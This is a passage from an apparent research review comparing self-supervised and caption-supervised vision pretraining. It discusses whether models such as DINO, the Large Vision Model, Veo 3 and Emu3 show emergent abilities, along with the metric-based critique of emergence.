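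For the main comparisons, Yang and colleagues used a 631-million-parameter network trained to imitate the full model. It beat an 841-million-parameter version of DINOv3 on depth estimation (an error of 0.268 against 0.320) and robot-control tasks (a score of 78.4 against 75.3). The two were about even on segmentation. DINOv3 remained ahead on ImageNet, whose images were in its training data.

Yang and colleagues are enthusiastic about learning from pixels and think captions will eventually hold vision back, because people leave so much out of them. But in the supplement to *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, they concede something close to Zhang's complaint. They write that random masking is "an artificial distortion" that introduces unwanted biases, and that static images seem to need some such distortion before a network can learn from them. They propose moving to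 video.

### Where language supervision still leads

Fan and colleagues showed that self-supervised encoders overtake CLIP on equal data, but their best encoder, Web-DINO, did not overtake the best caption-trained one, SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 averaged 62.0 on their question-answering tests with about 400 million parameters, while Web-DINO needed seven billion parameters and more detailed input images to reach 59.9. This is weak evidence about which method learns faster, because SigLIP 2 had processed more than five times as many images during training. But a company building a product would get more from the smaller model.

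Captions also help most on tasks that involve matching pictures with words. Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder to work with a frozen DINOv3 encoder, which let users search for images by description. The combined system ranked the right picture first 45.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for SigLIP 2 and 57.1% for the Perception Encoder.

It is still unclear how much of the advantage comes from language and how much from data. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compares CLIP and DINO under identical settings, apart from the captions. A linear classifier did about equally well with either model's output, which suggests that CLIP's larger datasets, up to 100 times the size of DINO's, account for a good part of its usual lead. *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) describes a multimodal system that learns partly by predicting another encoder's output. Predicting DINOv2's output worked better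 than predicting CLIP's or SigLIP 2's on tests that require close attention to the image, although the system itself used SigLIP 2 to encode its images.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) favours language in a different form. The researchers added vision to existing language models and compared a pretrained MetaCLIP encoder with one trained from scratch alongside the language model. The encoder trained from scratch did better. They suggest that it could learn from the first step what the language model needed, while MetaCLIP's features lacked fine detail and needed reshaping. This approach is close to the one Zhang's group took with Vary, but the comparison was with an encoder trained by caption matching, so it doesn't show how a DINO encoder would have done.

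### Better representations and new abilities

The general claim that image pretraining without language scales poorly was defensible in 2022 but is wrong now. Zhang's point about emergence is harder to refute with these results, because nearly all of them measure how useful an encoder's output is to something else.

In the question-answering tests, that something else is Llama. If the question is which of two bars in a chart is taller, the encoder has to preserve the heights of the bars and the words beneath them. Llama interprets the question, compares the heights and writes the answer, and it learned to do most of this from text. When a larger encoder raises the score, it does so by passing Llama more information from the image, but the encoder still can't take a question on its own.

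Text also influenced which images the encoders were trained on. MetaCLIP's creators chose images by checking captions against a long list of words and phrases, so Web-DINO and Pixio learned from images that someone had thought worth describing. Fan and colleagues' chart filter was a model trained on language. DINOv3 depends less on text, although it also used datasets that people had organised by category.

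There are hints of emergence in the loose sense. Fan and colleagues found that, with more training, images that Web-DINO represented as similar increasingly had captions that Llama represented as similar, although Web-DINO had never seen a caption. Goyal and colleagues reported that SEER had learned information about where photographs were taken. Neither property was a training objective. But using these properties still requires building a classifier or attaching a language model, and the reported gains are mostly gradual, with no threshold like the one for arithmetic in GPT-3.

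DINOv3 suggests that a shortage of computing power is not the whole reason vision models have shown no emergence like that of language models. It processed about 3.7 million image patches per step for a million steps. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each patch, its training took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, several times the amount at which GPT-3's arithmetic began to improve. The comparison is rough because an image patch is not equivalent to a word, and the threshold for a vision model might be higher.

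## Have vision models shown emergent abilities?

Vision models have shown emergent abilities in the loose sense. The first clear case came in 2021, about a year before Zhang turned away from pure vision. Vision models that can take on new tasks from a user's description or demonstration, as GPT-3 did, are harder to find, and the models that do this best also learned from text.

### DINO's attention maps

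Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, the ancestor of DINOv3, which learns from images without any text. Its training uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, and a set of crops from one photograph. In the usual setting, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes it, two large crops each cover at least 32% of the picture and eight small ones each cover between 5% and 32%. The student processes all ten, the teacher only the large ones. Each network divides a probability of 1 among a long list of outputs that have no meaning in advance, and the student learns to match the teacher:

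loss = −Σₖ Tₖ log Sₖ

Tₖ and Sₖ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to output k, each for a different crop of the photograph. The loss adjusts only the student, and the teacher is a slowly changing copy of the student, as in BYOL.

This loss does not reward the student for finding the boundaries between objects and background. A vision Transformer of this kind has an extra vector that summarises the image, and attention weights set how much that vector takes from each patch. Yet when Caron and colleagues mapped these weights, the largest ones traced the shapes of objects, including a small flag and some half-hidden bushes.

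They measured the effect on photographs with known object outlines. For each photograph, they kept the patches that held 60% of the attention, then divided the area these patches shared with the true object by the total area the two covered. DINO scored 45.9%, a network of the same size trained on labels scored 27.3%, and a random baseline scored 22.0%. The figures come from whichever part of the attention layer matched best, which raises them somewhat, though the label-trained network had the same advantage. DINO could also follow objects through a video, without further training, by matching patches from frame to frame. On that test it scored 69.9, the label-trained network scored 66.0, and a system built for the task scored 81.8.

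An overlap of 45.9% would be poor for a real segmentation system, and DINO cannot name what it outlines. Still, this is emergence in the loose sense, and it is a problem for the argument about hand-picked invariances, because the designers who chose the crops did not specify the outlines. It is not emergence in the strict sense of Wei and colleagues, because a network with only 21 million parameters already had the property. It came from the training method and had little to do with scale.

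### The Large Vision Model

DINO cannot take requests. In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, Bai, Geng and colleagues (2023) tried to build a vision model that could take them without words. Their Large Vision Model (LVM) is trained on what they call visual sentences, which are sequences of up to 16 images. A separate network first turns each image into 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and a Transformer built like the LLaMA language model then predicts the next token in the sequence. The team trained four versions, with 300 million to three billion parameters, on 1.64 billion images, or 420 billion tokens.

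About nine tenths of the images were standalone. The rest came from videos, from 3D objects seen from successive angles, and from annotated datasets whose annotations the team had converted into images. For example, a visual sentence might contain a photograph, its edge map, another photograph, its edge map, and so on.

This lets the user set a task by example. To get the edge map of a photograph, the user shows the model seven other photographs, each followed by its edge map, and then the new photograph. The most likely continuation is the new photograph's edge map, so the model produces it, just as GPT-3 continues a list of translations. On a test of separating an object from its background, the LVM scored 48 to 51, depending on the set of images, while the best earlier method of prompting with pictures scored 24 to 30. The LVM also located 81.2% of key points on objects in a dataset it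 had not trained on, compared with 78.6% for a specialised system.

When the examples were meant to show counting, the model treated the task as a change of style and drew an apple in the shape of a pear. Given a set of pictures with one odd one out, it drew another odd picture instead of picking out the existing one. It also could not continue sequences of digits. Bai and colleagues attribute part of these failures to the prompts, since a few pictures usually fit more than one rule. A written instruction would have made clear whether the user wanted counting or restyling.

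How much of this is emergent depends on the task. The training data included edge maps, depth maps and segmentation as pictures, so the model was trained fairly directly on those tasks. Other tasks were new, such as combining object rotation with key point tracking, or completing puzzles from non-verbal IQ tests. These are better candidates for emergence, but the evidence is a handful of pictures, and Bai and colleagues say that seeing the ability in the IQ puzzles takes "considerable squinting".

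The LVM showed no threshold either. Larger versions got gradually better at predicting the right answer on all four tasks in the scaling test. However, the LVM was probably too small to test for emergence in the strict sense. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the largest version took about 7.6 × 10²¹ operations to train, well under half the amount at which GPT-3's arithmetic began to improve. Bai and colleagues made a similar point about size and wrote that the question of emergence in large vision models "remains wide open".

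### Veo 3

The most impressive abilities so far belong to a video generator, Google's Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. To have it solve a maze, they supplied a drawing of the maze and asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green one. They call this a "chain of frames", after the chains of written steps that language models use to work through problems. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 exploratory tasks and seven measured ones.

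Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, while Veo 2, announced about half a year earlier, solved 14%. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 produced the right number up to 93% of the time, again with ten attempts, and Veo 2 did no better than chance. Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, against 0.90 for the best specialised system. Counting the best of ten attempts is generous, because a user without an answer key would have to work out which attempt was right.

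Some results were much worse. Veo 3 completed visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one-in-three rate of random guessing, which suggests a consistent error and not just noise. It also failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door. Results also depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random ones.

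According to Wiedemer and colleagues, Google trained Veo for only one of these tasks, removing noise from images, so most of them count as emergent in the loose sense. Veo 3 also attempts new tasks from a prompt, which vision-only encoders cannot do. Emergence in the strict sense is untested, because Veo 2 and Veo 3 are successive products rather than two sizes of one design.

But Veo 3's results don't show whether vision alone produces such abilities. The model follows written prompts, so it must have learned from videos paired with text. A language model also rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry test or a robot-navigation task from the picture alone. This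 is good evidence that the video model contributes something of its own, but its abilities may still depend on the captions in its training data. A cleaner test would train a video model of similar size without captions and prompt it with example clips, as Bai and colleagues did with pictures.

### Models that mix text and images

*Emu3* (2024) describes a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that goes further than Veo in using a single objective. The model has eight billion parameters and predicts the next token in sequences of text, images and video. It doesn't use a CLIP encoder or start from a language model. A 512-by-512-pixel image becomes 4,096 tokens. In most training sequences the caption comes before the image's tokens, so the model learns to generate images from captions, but in some the caption comes last, so that it also learns to describe images.

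Emu3 scored 0.66 on GenEval, which tests whether a picture matches its prompt, after a language model had expanded the short prompts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 scored about the same, at 0.67, and Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.55. The result supports the idea that next-token prediction can work for pictures. It cannot show what a model would learn from pictures alone, because captions appear throughout the training data, written by another model that had been trained on about a million GPT-4V captions. Emu3 also needed two further rounds of training on images with text to answer questions about images.

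Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, makes a stronger claim for the successor, Emu3.5. In an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that with more parameters, data and computing power, the model begins to show emergent abilities to understand and predict the physical world. That would be close to emergence in the strict sense, but he gave no measurements, and Emu3.5 belongs to the same family of mixed models.

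*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (July 2026) tests whether images can improve a language model. Yiming Zhang (not Xiangyu Zhang), Zhao and colleagues continued training existing Qwen and Llama models on scientific documents. One version of each model was trained on text that software had extracted from the documents (about 80 billion tokens), and the other on images of the same pages (about 20 billion tokens). The image-trained version learned to predict the representation of the next patch of the page, using a contrastive loss like SimCLR's. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning.

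The versions trained on pictures did better in all 16 comparisons on text-only tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.1's score rose from 39.7% to 43.9% with extracted text and to 47.1% with page images. Many of the other gaps were under one point. The advantage was largest on questions that relied heavily on figures, equations and tables, and it disappeared on those that were mostly plain text. Page images and their matching texts also had much more similar representations after the training, although nobody had paired the two. The average similarity for 100 pairs rose from 0.63 to 0.91.

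That last effect is emergent in the loose sense, and it counts against the view that images are a poor source of knowledge in general. But pages from physics papers are mostly text. The starting models had also already learned from enormous amounts of text, and the new training included more text alongside the pages. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), on a scientific model released a month later, treats the method as a complement to text pretraining, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

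### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

None of these models crossed a threshold like the one in GPT-3's arithmetic. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such thresholds come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then roughly

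probability that the whole answer is right = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of answers that are completely right grows more than fivefold. A researcher who gives credit only for complete answers sees a sudden new ability, while one who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress. Small tests make the jump look sharper still. With an accuracy per token of 0.5, a model would most likely get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, and the researcher would record the ability as absent. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the curves they measured had the predicted shape.)

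They tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. As the models got larger, accuracy on whole answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that another researcher had marked as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

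They then produced the effect in vision. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell gradually as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the count jumped sharply. They chose vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had observed an abrupt transition there. That may be partly because the usual vision tests obscure such jumps. ImageNet requires one answer per picture, and a segmentation score pools many pixels, so neither requires ten correct steps in a row.

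The objection does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, rose sharply once a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under two scoring rules that give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, both conclude that metrics account for some jumps but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

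The contrast attributed to Zhang is weaker if "emergent" means sudden. Language models may improve more smoothly than people thought in 2022, and vision models may look smoother than they are. The contrast still holds in the loose sense. A language model that gets four in five additions right can add, however gradually it reached that point, and a user can ask it to add by typing the sum. A SimCLR or MAE encoder has no way to receive such a request, however it is scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a further criticism, that many supposedly separate abilities reflect a single ability to learn a task from the prompt. If so, the gap between language and vision is mostly a gap in this one ability, and the most relevant vision-only experiment is the LVM, with its rows of example pictures.

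### Why vision researchers think there is a gap

Some researchers attribute the lack of emergence in vision models to the nature of images. The 2023 essay *Vision Foundation Models Are Utterly Useless*, available in a machine translation, discusses ViT-22B, a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters. By the essay's count, its training covered about three trillion image tokens, twice the training volume of the largest LLaMA model at the time, but brought only marginal gains on existing tests. The author argues that images, unlike text, don't state how concepts relate to one another. In this view, photographs can't teach a model "and", "or" and "not", so it cannot infer that a forest with a bicycle in it is probably a park. The author concludes that more parameters will not bring vision a "ChatGPT moment".

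This is close to the argument reconstructed for Zhang, and it has similar weaknesses. ViT-22B learned from labels, so it is poor evidence about self-supervised training. The claim about relations is also too strong, because the LVM learned to continue pairs such as a photograph and its edge map, which involve a relation between two images. Even according to the essay, methods that predict one part of an image from another, such as the joint-embedding architecture of Assran and colleagues, partly supply what is missing.

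Bai and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the data. Web pages contain many of what they call natural demonstrations, such as a sentence beside its translation or a question followed by its answer, so a language model trains on many worked examples of tasks without anyone preparing them. Photographs rarely come with such demonstrations, so the team had to build them from annotated datasets. If this is the main obstacle, vision researchers could remove it by collecting better data, although picture prompts would still be ambiguous.

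Saining Xie, a co-author of MAE, agrees that text gives language models an advantage but draws the opposite lesson. According to JEPAwiki's *Saining Xie Interview*, which quotes from a seven-hour video interview, Xie describes language modelling as strongly supervised learning, because people spent thousands of years putting their knowledge into words. On this view, comparing GPT-3 with MAE is unfair, because only GPT-3 had human supervision. Xie calls language "an opiate", a shortcut that improves results at once but keeps researchers from solving the harder problem of learning directly from the world. Xie wants to train on video and build world models, and has a stake in the answer, having co-founded AMI Labs with Yann LeCun to pursue this approach.

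Others share the view that text leaves too much out. According to The Decoder, a team from Meta and New York University called text a lossy compression of reality in the paper *Beyond Language Modeling* and compared language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know only shadows on a wall. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making*, point out that text and video are both plentiful on the internet and both allow large-scale self-supervised learning. They regard video as a neglected opportunity because it records physical facts that are hard to put into words.

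Huang partly agrees with each side. Huang thinks the relations among words in a novel are far more complex than those among pixels, which would explain why language came first. But Huang also thinks next-token prediction will work for any kind of data, and that only the supply of language data is running out.

In an article quoted in Woods's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (2026), Vincent Sitzmann, a vision researcher at MIT, complains that vision researchers keep adapting models to narrow tasks such as tracking points or reconstructing 3D shapes. He says world models skip those steps and solve a much more general problem. Wiedemer and colleagues compare machine vision today with language processing a few years ago, when each task still had its own model, and they think Veo 3's successors could bring vision a "GPT-3 moment".
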